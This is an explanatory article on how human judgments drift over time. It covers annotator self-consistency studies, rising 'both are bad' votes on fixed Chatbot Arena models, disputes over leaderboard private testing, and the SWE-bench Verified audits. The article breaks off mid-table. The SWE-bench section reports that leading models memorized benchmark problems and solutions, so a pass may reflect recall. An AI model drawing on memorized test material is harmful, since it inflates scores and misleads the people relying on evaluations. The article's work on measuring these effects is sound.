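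Two different raters gave the same label 66.7% of the time, so a rater's own earlier label predicted their next one only slightly better than another rater's label did. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed, and people would probably be more consistent on a random sample.

The kidney study and the study by Abercrombie and colleagues found similar rates of inconsistency when the rates are measured the same way. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues counted departures from a person's usual answer and found rates of 6% to 20%. Abercrombie and colleagues instead compared one pair of answers, and 25.6% of repeated answers differed on the offensive-language task, which has two labels. A rater who departed at random from their usual label 15% of the time, which is within the kidney study's range, would produce almost exactly that figure, since 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 =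 25.5%.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-consistency would help explain why raters disagree with one another. When raters disagree about an item, it is probably subjective if each rater is self-consistent, and probably ambiguous or difficult if they are not. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relationship with the raters' consistency or agreement. The two researchers also agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47, so the idea is unproven but still plausible. The test may have failed because they could not identify ambiguous items reliably.

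Few projects collect the data needed to tell changed views from noise. Abercrombie and colleagues found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language research reported self-consistency, and 15 of those did not make clear how much time had passed between the two judgments. In two studies they cite, consistency fell as that interval grew.

In an experiment on hate speech, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement*, asked people to judge material at different times and in English and German. Earlier research suggested that offensive phrases seem milder in a second language, so the researchers expected raters to be less consistent when the language changed, but they did not find this. Average self-consistency was 74.5%, close to the result for the four tasks.

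For ratings on a scale, self-consistency depends on how large a change counts as inconsistent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then judge them again about a week later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, but only 14% moved from one side of the midpoint to the other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that every repeated rating on a five-point scale was within one point of the original. This result is good, but the standard is lenient, because two ratings chosen at random would be that close 52% of the time. Reporting exact matches as well would make the result easier to judge.

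### One rater and three myths

Some changes look larger than they are because the analyst compares labels one position at a time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into passages and labelled each passage with one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "return". Shvets did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between attempts.

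The boundaries between passages were fairly consistent, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the labels were only 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, many of the changes came from Shvets using much the same functions but starting them one passage earlier or later. In *Inanna's Descent*, this happened 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. A line-by-line comparison counts such a shift as a disagreement on every line of the affected passage, even though the rater's overall reading of the story has hardly changed.

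The study has a single rater, who also designed the labels, and Shvets had not planned to look for the shift before noticing it in the data. The shift did not appear in the third myth. The rater also did not repeat the labeling after a short interval, so the data cannot distinguish reinterpretation over months from uncertainty that would have appeared on the same afternoon. Shvets proposes a short-interval retest as a next step.

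Shvets also suggests that checking whether a rater's boundaries change less than their labels when they repeat the task could help identify human work, because three AI models did not consistently show this gap. However, the models repeated the task almost immediately, and for one myth Gemini's gap was as large as the human's. This evidence is too weak to justify accusing a rater of relying on AI.

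### Which of two judgments should count

Suppose a person chose patient A in the first session and patient B in the last, and the change is too consistent to be noise. A developer who wants the system to follow that person's view still has to decide which answer to use, and that depends on why the person's choice changed.

If the person reflected and found a better reason, the later answer deserves more weight. In the study of social influence, Markiewicz and colleagues interviewed five raters after they had labeled the same dialogues twice. The raters described noticing manipulation in remarks they had first taken as irony, and hidden intent in statements that had seemed neutral. Their labels also became more specific. They kept the vague category "liking" only 41% of the time, often replacing it with the more precise "labeling". But they also rated their workload about a fifth higher after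 the last round, so raters can be both better informed and more tired when they make a later judgment.

Many participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer facts, and this change is harder to interpret. They may have discovered which facts mattered to them, which would favor their later answers. Or they may have started skipping facts to save effort, which would favor their earlier answers, when they had considered all eight. Somebody who decides that waiting time is morally irrelevant makes the same choices as somebody who no longer looks at it. Response times help only a little, because people speed up both with practice and when they stop paying attention.

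When inattention caused the change, neither answer should count more just because it came first or last. The majority answer across several repeats is a better guide, and if the answers look random, it may be best to leave them out. Random-looking answers can also come from someone who was paying attention but had no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish these "non-attitudes" from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but treating constructed preferences as weak evidence.

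When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any raters would flip some narrow majorities, so this figure should be compared with the change from removing the same number at random. Consistency also doesn't prove that a rater understood the question as intended. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, even if another rater takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

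Indifference calls for different treatment. Boerstler and colleagues note that a person who sees two patients as equally deserving may choose either one on different days without changing their principles. A "no preference" option would let people say so. The system would still need a fair way to choose, because the result matters to both patients.

Keeping both answers preserves information, and a person who chooses A in 75% of repeats can reasonably be said to weakly prefer A. But averaging the answers can misrepresent someone who changed their mind once and permanently. Five firm choices of A followed by five firm choices of B would average out to apparent indifference, which the person may never have felt. One could also argue for trusting neither answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that two incompatible moral judgments about the same act cannot both be correct, and that without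 an independent way to determine which is right, we cannot tell which to trust, if either.

Choices alone cannot settle these questions, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask for reasons. But the reasons people give can also be inaccurate. The participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each fact had influenced them, and these ratings matched the fitted models least well for the people with the most stable answers. They tended to name more facts than their choices depended on. Some of the raters Markiewicz and colleagues interviewed had noticed changes in their own labels that they could not fully explain.

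A practical approach is to show the rater both answers, in random order and without dates, and ask which one they now stand by and why. The reply is a third judgment and should have its own date. It should not replace the first two, because measuring consensus over time requires counting each judgment in the period when the rater made it. If a project overwrites a 2026 answer with a 2028 correction, the 2026 record will show a view the rater did not yet hold.

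## Chatbot Arena: harsher verdicts on unchanged models

The kidney study followed people for about a week. Finding out whether standards change over a year or more requires dated judgments of something that stays the same. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, happened to collect such judgments. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used them to examine the common complaint that AI assistants get worse after release. They found that voters increasingly rejected answers from models that had not changed.

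### Blind votes and a public log

A visitor to the site types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models it has chosen, labeled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations should not influence it.

LMSYS, the research organization that ran the site at the time, released a log of 1,799,991 of these "battles" from 24 April 2023 to 14 August 2024. Each record contains the two models' names, the vote, a timestamp and a code for the voter. It also includes the prompt's language, the number of turns, the length of the prompt and answers, and whether the conversation involved code, mathematics or a refusal. Seven tags describe the prompt's difficulty, such as whether it required problem solving or specialist knowledge. A single language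 model assigned all the tags afterward by the same written criteria, so a tag means the same thing for a 2023 prompt as for a 2024 one. The log does not include the text of prompts or answers.

OpenAI published "gpt-4-0314" as a version that would not change, but a name like "gemini-pro" could point to a newer model at any time. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted all 129 models by hand. They kept 33 dated versions and 73 models whose developers had published a single fixed set of weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), and excluded 23 names that could change. They also dropped votes from the days before May 2023, because the "both are bad" button had only just appeared. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of fixed models.

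### When a voter rejects both answers

Chen and colleagues describe each vote with a simple threshold model. The voter perceives some quality in each answer, q_A and q_B, and has a standard r that an answer must reach to be acceptable:

both are bad if max(q_A, q_B) < r

Suppose a voter would give answer A 6 points out of 10 and answer B 4 points. The voter chooses A if their minimum standard is 5, but presses "both are bad" if it is 7, even though A is still better than B. Rejecting both answers is an *absolute judgment* because it depends on the voter's standard, whereas choosing between them is a *comparative judgment*, which requires only the two answers. Psychologists have long found comparative judgments to be more stable, so Chen and colleagues expected rejections to increase while the ranking of the models held steady.

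In this model, voters can reject the same two AI models more often because they raise their standard, because they look more closely and notice more flaws, or because something unrelated to them, such as harder prompts, makes the answers worse. Chen and colleagues call voters "pickier" in the first two cases and tried to rule out the third.

### Separating change over time from a changing mix of models

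The share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site hardly changed, at 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Yet the models had improved enormously. A typical model from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from the first, counting a tie as half a win. A changing mix of models can hide harsher verdicts, as in this invented example with two pairs:

| | Weak pair: "both are bad" | Strong pair: "both are bad" | Votes on the strong pair | Overall |
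|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 30% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| June | 35% | 15% | 75% | 20% |

Voters became harsher on both pairs by five points, but the overall figure stayed the same because more of the votes were on the strong pair. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues used a regression with a separate baseline for each pair:

rejection = α_pair + β × months since May 2023 + γ × prompt characteristics + error

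Rejection is 1 if the voter pressed "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. The baseline α_pair, called a *fixed effect*, accounts for everything constant about the two models, including how good they are. The coefficient β is the average monthly change. Because every pair has its own baseline, β depends only on comparisons between earlier and later votes on the same two models. Chen and colleagues added the optional prompt characteristics to check whether harder prompts explained the result. They also ran a version with a separate term for each calendar month, which can show jumps that a straight line would miss.

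The share of rejections averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 2.1). The standard error of 0.18 allows for similarities between votes on the same pair and for events that affect everyone in the same week, such as a news story or a fault on the site. Allowing only for similarities between votes on the same pair would have given a standard error of 0.07. The more than a million votes therefore provide much less evidence about a trend than the same number of independent votes would.

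A simpler comparison also shows rejections increasing. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of votes that were rejections rose for every pair, and their combined share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the combined share rose by about 1.5 points a month.

The ranking was steadier. In 2024, when voters chose one answer over the other, the stronger model's share of wins had a trend of 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, while rejections rose by about 14 points. If voters had simply become careless, the stronger model's share should have moved toward 50%. This stability began only in late 2023, though. In the first months, when there were few votes and models, the share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, and it never fully recovered.

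### Which records each test used

Chen and colleagues could test several other explanations because the log included more than the votes.

| Possible explanation | Records used | Monthly rise in rejections, in points |
|---|---|---|
| People asked harder questions | Language, code and math flags, difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| The site served the models differently | Answer length, to find models whose answers stayed about as long | 1.16 |
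| A redesign of the page changed the votes | Timestamps and the software's public change history | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| Different people were voting | Voter codes, to compare each voter with their own earlier votes | 1.90 |
| Voters changed and met different models | Voter codes and model names, to follow one voter on one pair | 2.30 |

The log has no background data on the voters, so Chen and colleagues could not reweight the pool as an analyst can with DIVE. Instead, they used the voter codes to compare each voter's earlier and later votes. The figure of 1.90 comes from 24,508 codes that appeared over at least a month, which made up 6% of the codes but 29% of the votes. Comparing the same voter on the same pair is stricter, but that comparison uses only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

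People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later. Chen and colleagues suggest that people's standards rise as they get used to better AI, wherever they encounter it, so newcomers would arrive with higher standards. Voters were no harsher just after a battle that included a strong model, so a single strong answer seems to have little effect.

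This explanation fits the data, but the log does not record which other AI systems people used. The average quality of models on the site also rose almost linearly, so its effect cannot be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

### Reasons for caution about the voters

Random errors like those that set the baseline noise in the kidney study would not produce a steady rise across a million votes. The evidence is weaker on what the records represent.

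**A voter code may not represent one person.** LMSYS derived the codes from network addresses. People in an office or university may share an address, so an apparent change in one voter could be a change in who is using it. Someone who votes at home and at work may have two addresses, so an apparent newcomer could be a regular visitor on a new network. Such mix-ups probably don't account for the whole rise, but they weaken the evidence about individuals.

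**The tags describe prompts only roughly.** Two requests may both be tagged as problem solving even if one is far harder. The recorded facts about prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues calculated what would happen if unrecorded features were as closely linked to the trend as the recorded ones. The trend would fall to 0.98 points a month if recorded and unrecorded features together explained 10% of the variation, and to zero if they explained 23%. Explaining 23% would be a lot for individual yes-or-no votes, but nobody can rule it out without the text.

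An earlier release could help a little. LMSYS (2023) published 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023 with full text, votes and anonymized user IDs. Researchers could look for prompts that people resubmitted later, but they would also need the text of later conversations.

**Fixed models did not always give similar answers over time.** Chen and colleagues tested whether the average length of answers from 40 models stayed stable, allowing for the opponent, the prompt's length and whether the prompt was in English. Only eight models passed. Answers from one open model, llama-3-70b-instruct, grew 5.9% longer each month. The site may have changed the model's settings, or people may have asked it for longer answers. Rejections rose more slowly for pairs of the eight stable models, at 1.16 points a month instead of 1.71. Part of the overall rise may therefore come from changes in the answers,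 although the stable pairs also covered different models and dates.

The rise was uneven. Most of the votes (92%) came in 2024, and half were on pairs that the site had used for about two months or less. Among pairs that lasted at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. There were also sudden jumps, including one of 8.7 points around 7 August 2024, when daily traffic surged. A gradual change in people's standards would not cause such a jump, but an influx of different visitors might. Leaving out that last week lowers the estimate only to 1.56.

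Even if voters did become pickier, the votes don't show whether they raised their standards or looked more closely. In the earlier example, a voter with a standard of 5 would also reject both answers after spotting an error that lowered answer A from 6 points to 4. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues propose using answers with known flaws. Scrutiny would have increased if later voters found more of the flaws, while the standard would have risen if they found the same number but rejected more answers.

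Developers who combine "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from different years for training may be mixing different standards, so they should keep the date with each label. But if the newer verdicts came from people noticing real errors, developers would want to keep those verdicts.

### Removing the shared rise

Anyone following a single model's rejections would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse. Chen and colleagues examined 18 fixed models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months, and 17 had a significant rise. To find out how much of it was common to all models, they took these steps for each one:

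1. Set aside every pair that includes the model.
2. Use the remaining pairs to estimate how much the rejection rate changed in each calendar month, with a separate baseline for each pair.
3. Subtract that month's change from the verdicts on the model's own pairs.
4. Estimate the trend that is left, again with a baseline for each pair.

Suppose the rejection rate for a model's own pairs rises from 14% in January to 22% in June, while the rate for other models' pairs rises by 7 points. The correction subtracts those 7 points, which lowers the June figure to 15%. Only one point of the eight-point rise, or 0.2 points a month, is specific to this model's pairs.

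The correction reduced the average trend for the 18 models from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. A developer might investigate these four for a real change in the model.

The other pairs work as anchor items because their models stay fixed. The correction leaves out the model under examination, because including it would partly cancel out any real decline in that model. The result is good evidence that most of the rise was not specific to individual models. It does not prove that voters caused the rise, since the correction would also remove the effect of harder prompts or a new page layout if these affected all models equally.

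Fixed models are also imperfect anchors, because they receive new prompts every day. Chen and colleagues suggest that saved prompts with saved answers would be stricter anchors. They also suggest asking voters in every battle which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. This would record the comparative and absolute judgments separately, whereas a vote of "both are bad" doesn't show which answer was less bad.

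If people now need more from AI, a fall in satisfaction with an old model is useful information, and correcting for the rising standard would remove it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the raw and corrected figures.

### How school tests rescore old answers

Educational testers have dealt with this problem for decades. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, compares students' performance across years, and some of its questions require written answers. If scores fall, the students may have done worse or the scorers may have become stricter. NAEP therefore uses *trend scoring*, in which current scorers also score answers from an earlier assessment. In 2020, for example, scorers rescored nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. (NCES is the National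 Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP.)

A saved NAEP answer is a better anchor than a fixed chatbot, because scorers judge the same piece of writing each time. They also follow a written guide for each question, while Arena's voters use whatever standard they like. NAEP tests scorers on answers from previous years before they start, and records how trainers decided to score unusual answers so that later teams can apply the guide in the same way.

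In a separate check of consistency within a single year, a second scorer rescores 5% of answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones. NCES expects the old and new scores to agree about as closely as two scorers did in the earlier year. Lower agreement suggests that scoring has changed, but an analyst has to compare the average scores to see whether it became harsher or more lenient.

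Researchers in educational measurement also use statistical models of rater drift. For an answer that either passes or fails, a simple version is:

ln(chance of passing / chance of failing) = student's ability − question's difficulty − rater's severity

An analyst can look for drift by estimating rater severity separately for each period. This works only if something links the periods, such as old answers rescored by new scorers. Otherwise, the analyst can't tell weaker students from stricter raters. The month terms in the Arena study play much the same role as severity, except that all voters share them.

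Rescoring can still mislead if the sample is unrepresentative. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), a research report on trend scoring, warns that both the agreement rate and a standard test for a change in average scores can be substantially wrong. Suppose 80% of answers are correct and every scorer misjudges one answer in ten. The first scorers will mark 74% of answers as correct. If the testers rescore equal numbers of answers marked correct and incorrect, new scorers with the same standard will mark about 61% of the sample as correct, compared with 50% the first time. They will seem more lenient because many of the answers first marked incorrect were actually correct. Weighting the two groups by their original shares, 74% and 26%, brings the new figure back to 74%. The report recommends this reweighting, although reweighting does not guarantee that the usual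 significance tests will work.

Records of the scoring procedure matter too. According to NCES, agreement statistics for NAEP's writing test changed significantly between 2002 and 2007, mainly because of a change in procedure. In 2002, two or more scorers often discussed difficult answers, but in 2007 everybody scored alone. A reader who did not know whether the scorers had talked to each other could easily misread the agreement figures, as with the Setswana raters.

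### The dispute over Arena's rankings

The public leaderboard can be unfair even if voters have a stable preference for the stronger model. The log omits facts that affect the rankings, such as why the site retired a model and which unreleased versions a company tested first. Singh, Nan and colleagues investigated these in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using public data and about 5,800 battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard.

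"The Leaderboard Illusion" reported that some companies had tested many versions privately and could publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The site also showed some companies' models much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles in a day, while the highest daily figure for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. The site had quietly stopped using 205 of 243 public models, although its official list of retired models had only 47.

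Arena, as the site's operator is now called, replied that any company could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy in March 2024. It said it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. It also promised to mark retired models more clearly.

Part of the dispute comes from different definitions of "open". Arena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard and gave a figure of 40.9%. But the 8.9% in *The Leaderboard Illusion* covers only fully open-source models. The paper counts models that publish only their weights separately, at 29.7%, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

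How much private testing raises a score is harder to determine. As a test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a company that can choose the higher score still benefits from that noise.

The size of that benefit depends on the number of votes. The intervals of about 21 points either way imply a standard error of roughly 11 points. The best of two equal versions would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points. Arena estimates a benefit of 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation, but Arena objected that these depend on how much the researchers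 assumed the versions differ in quality. If one version really is better, its higher score is deserved, provided the company releases it. Companies that can test only one version are still at a disadvantage, because they get less feedback.

That condition was not always met. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles and added the public version separately. Recording the exact version name would have prevented the confusion only if readers could also tell how that version differed from the one they could download.

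These problems affect the study of harsher verdicts less than they affect the rankings. Showing a model more often changes how many votes its pairs receive, but each pair still has its own baseline. Retiring old models is a greater threat, because correcting for changing standards requires unchanged models that stay on the site.

### Two votes that change first place

The top of the ranking can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a smaller Arena dataset of 57,477 votes. Removing two of them moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version.

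The reason lies in how Arena calculates scores. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and takes account of the opponents. On Arena's scale, a model that leads by d points has an expected score of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a lead of 300 points, the expected score is about 0.85. A win exceeds it by 0.15 and a loss falls short by 0.85, so an upset has nearly six times as much influence as an expected win. Both votes that Huang and colleagues removed were losses to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. This dataset included the conversations, so the researchers could check them. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated both verdicts as untypical of what users would prefer.

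Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes to remove, so losing two random votes would almost never have this effect. The two leading models were also nearly tied. The result is a good reason to ignore tiny gaps at the top, but not to think that a model in 40th place might be the best. For comparison, removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games changed the top team in a ranking made with the same method.

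The top ranking was harder to change in MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, before a different model came first. They attribute this to the expert judges and the questions. But MT-bench had only six models, so its leader may simply have had a clearer advantage.

### What Arena publishes now

Arena has since made its methods much easier to follow. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its ranking software is open source, and it publicly lists every model it has retired from battles. Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the model after its release. Each rank now comes with a range of places the model could plausibly hold, which makes near-ties visible. Arena has also released the full history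 of its leaderboards, which contains dated scores but not individual votes.

The policy does not meet every demand from Singh and colleagues, who wanted Arena to publish the results of all private tests. Companies still receive these results privately and can withdraw a model during testing. Arena guarantees that at least 20% of battles will involve only public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one.

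Arena releases only part of its voting data, although it says anyone can use that part to audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can run the ranking software on the released votes to check that it works as described, but they cannot reproduce the current scores without the unreleased data. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site that runs the same kind of blind comparison and publishes its data continuously. The site had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026.

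Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* is particularly useful for extending the study beyond August 2024. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In May 2026, it began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats with a single model. Voters in these battles can only choose A or B, so adding their votes would lower the share of "both are bad" votes even if nobody's standard had changed. Arena also found that these voters tended to favor the answer on the left, and corrected the scores for this.

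The prompt tags have changed as well. Arena (2025) reported that the mix of prompt categories shifted largely because a different language model was assigning them. An analyst who combined the old and new tags might conclude that people had started asking for different things. Retagging all the prompts with one model, as LMSYS did for the 2024 log, would avoid this.

Arena also uses a form of anchoring on its newer leaderboard of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), Arena has tied agents' scores to a set of established models since 18 November 2026, so that a model's score does not fall merely because the average competitor has improved. Users can still view the raw scores.

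## SWE-bench Verified: published quality judgments that were later revised

Voters in the Arena study came to judge the same models more harshly. People also changed their minds about whether the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, were fair, though the problems had not changed. In 2024, developers recruited by OpenAI approved 500 problems. In 2026, engineers reviewed 138 of them and found serious faults in 82.

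### How hidden tests grade a fix

The problems come from SWE-bench, a 2023 collection drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. The AI model receives the issue and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. Software grades the patch with two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, to check that nothing else has broken. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

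The projects' developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fixes, so a test may require details that the issue never mentions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a case where a user reports that a software library ignores a setting called "copy". The test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion the model cannot see, so almost any sensible fix would fail.

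### Three developers and the harshest verdict

To find such problems, 93 developers experienced in Python judged 1,699 randomly chosen items. They first had to pass a test using items that OpenAI's engineers had labeled carefully. For each item, they rated from 0 to 3 how unclear its description was and how seriously its tests might reject valid solutions. A rating of 0 or 1 meant no problem or a minor one, while a 2 or 3 meant that OpenAI should discard the item. The developers also estimated how long a fix would take and could report other major faults in their own words.

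Three developers rated each problem, and OpenAI used the most severe rating, so one serious rating was enough to remove a problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of problems for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, many for both, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. It then chose 500 of the roughly 540 that remained, including as many of the hardest as possible.

This rule catches more faults than a majority vote, but it also discards more sound problems. Suppose each developer, judging independently, notices a real fault 60% of the time and wrongly flags 10% of sound problems. Under OpenAI's rule, three developers would catch 94% of the faulty problems and discard 27% of the sound ones. With a majority vote, they would catch 65% and discard 3%. OpenAI accepted the loss of sound problems to have more confidence in the rest.

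GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on the filtered set, SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed unfair problems and not just hard ones.

### The 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems had caused the slowdown, OpenAI reviewed the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported.

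They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests were too narrow because they required particular implementation details. One test imported a function named "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned and a fix did not need. In another 26, the tests were too wide because they checked features outside the description. In one of these, the developers had fixed three issues at once and tested all three, but the model was given only one. The remaining seven had other faults.

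OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had memorized parts of some problems or their solutions. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. A pass on an unfair test may therefore reflect memorization more than skill. Because of the unfair tests and the memorization, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

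### Why 59.4% is not the benchmark's error rate

The audited problems were ones that models had failed, not a random sample. Unfair tests cause models to fail, so they make up a larger share of failed problems than of the whole benchmark. That share grows as models improve. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 problems have unfair tests that no model can pass. A model that solves 33 problems fails 67, of which 20 (30%) have unfair tests. On the same benchmark, a model that solves 75 fails only 25, of which 20 (80%) have unfair tests.

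If the engineers were right about all 82 problems, at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. If 5% of the 362 problems that the audit did not cover are also faulty, the overall rate is about 20%. Even problems that models solve can have unfair tests, because a model may happen to choose the detail that the tests require.

An earlier estimate, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), also started from problems that models had failed to solve. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of five top submissions had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. They estimated an overall error rate of 5% to 10%, assuming that problems most submissions solved are sound. OpenAI's minimum is well above this range, even though Brand and Denain deliberately counted doubtful cases as invalid.

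Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to check all 500 problems for unfair tests, meaning tests that would reject a reasonable fix. Both models flagged 117 problems (23%). They flagged 85% of the problems that none of the top 30 submissions had solved and 5% of those that at least 90% of those submissions had solved. On a separate set of clear cases, the pair caught 89% of unfair tests and wrongly flagged 4% of fair ones. If those rates hold here, the two kinds of error roughly cancel out, and 23% is a reasonable estimate of the share of problems with unfair tests. Nobody has measured the pair's accuracy on borderline problems.

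### What changed between the two rounds

Every problem in the 2026 audit had already passed three reviewers, so each of the 82 findings of fault reversed an earlier verdict. The rounds of review differed in several ways.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reviewed | 1,699 chosen at random | 138 that o3 often failed |
| Raters per problem | 3 | At least 6, plus a team that checked reported faults |
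| Verdict | Severity of unclear descriptions and unfair tests | Serious fault or not, and its type |
| Published with the results | Individual judgments and guidelines | Totals and a few examples |

The larger panels could explain many of the reversals. If each rater has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle fault, three raters will all miss it about 34% of the time. With six new raters, there is an 88% chance that at least one will notice it.

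Stronger models also provided new evidence. In 2024, GPT-4o failed two thirds of the approved problems, so a failure was weak evidence that a particular problem was unfair. By 2026, repeated failure by a strong model was a good reason to look closely at a problem's tests.

The standard may have changed as well. A developer who noticed in 2024 that a test would reject an unusual but valid fix could have given the test a 1, and the problem would have stayed in the benchmark, even though a reviewer in 2026 might have called the same fault serious.

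OpenAI could help separate these explanations by publishing the list of 82 problems so that anyone could look up their 2024 ratings. Many ratings of 1 would suggest a stricter standard, while ratings of 0 would suggest that the first raters had missed the fault. OpenAI could also have new engineers rate a random mix of approved and discarded problems under the 2024 guidelines, without telling them which were which.

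Verdicts can differ even when the problems and the date are the same. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the 731 public problems in SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 problems as suspicious, and these were reviewed twice. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the problems the filter did not flag. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. It also renamed "narrow tests" as "overly strict tests" and "wide tests" as "underspecified prompts", so comparing this audit with the earlier one requires matching the old names to the new.

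### What others found in the released judgments

OpenAI released each developer's ratings and notes from 2024, so other researchers can combine the ratings differently, such as by majority vote, and see which removed problems would return to the benchmark. They can also check whether the developers followed the rating guidelines.

For *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), researchers at Zhejiang University reduced each rating to "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and kept only the problems on which all three developers agreed. This left 1,110 problems rated for the clarity of the description and 981 for the quality of the tests. Even on this simpler scale, the developers disagreed about the tests for 42% of the 1,699 problems.

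Two of the researchers then looked for unanimous labels that contradicted OpenAI's own criteria. They removed 34 clarity labels, mainly because essential information was available only through an external link, which raters were supposed to disregard under the criteria. They also removed 148 test labels, mainly because the tests required an exact error message that was not in the description. These 148 were about a fifth of the problems whose tests all three developers had accepted. The removed labels suggest oversights in 2024, since they contradicted the criteria that applied at the time.

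The researchers removed these labels instead of correcting them because each came with a note explaining the rater's reasons. Changing only the label would have made it contradict the note, and rewriting the note would have presented the researchers' opinion as the original rater's.

Aggarwal and Hu used the judgments to test their two language models. Their examples of unfair tests included 112 discarded problems whose tests all three developers had rated unfair. Their examples of fair tests were problems that all three had approved and nearly all top submissions had solved.

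### Why a score needs a label version

When reviewers correct a benchmark, a model's score can change even if its answers do not. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions. Reviewers later remove five faulty questions, leaving 95, and correct the official answers to three of those.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under version 1 | 70 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Correct answers on the five removed questions | −1 | −4 |
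| Answers that matched only the old official answer | −1 | −3 |
| Answers that match only the new official answer | +2 | 0 |
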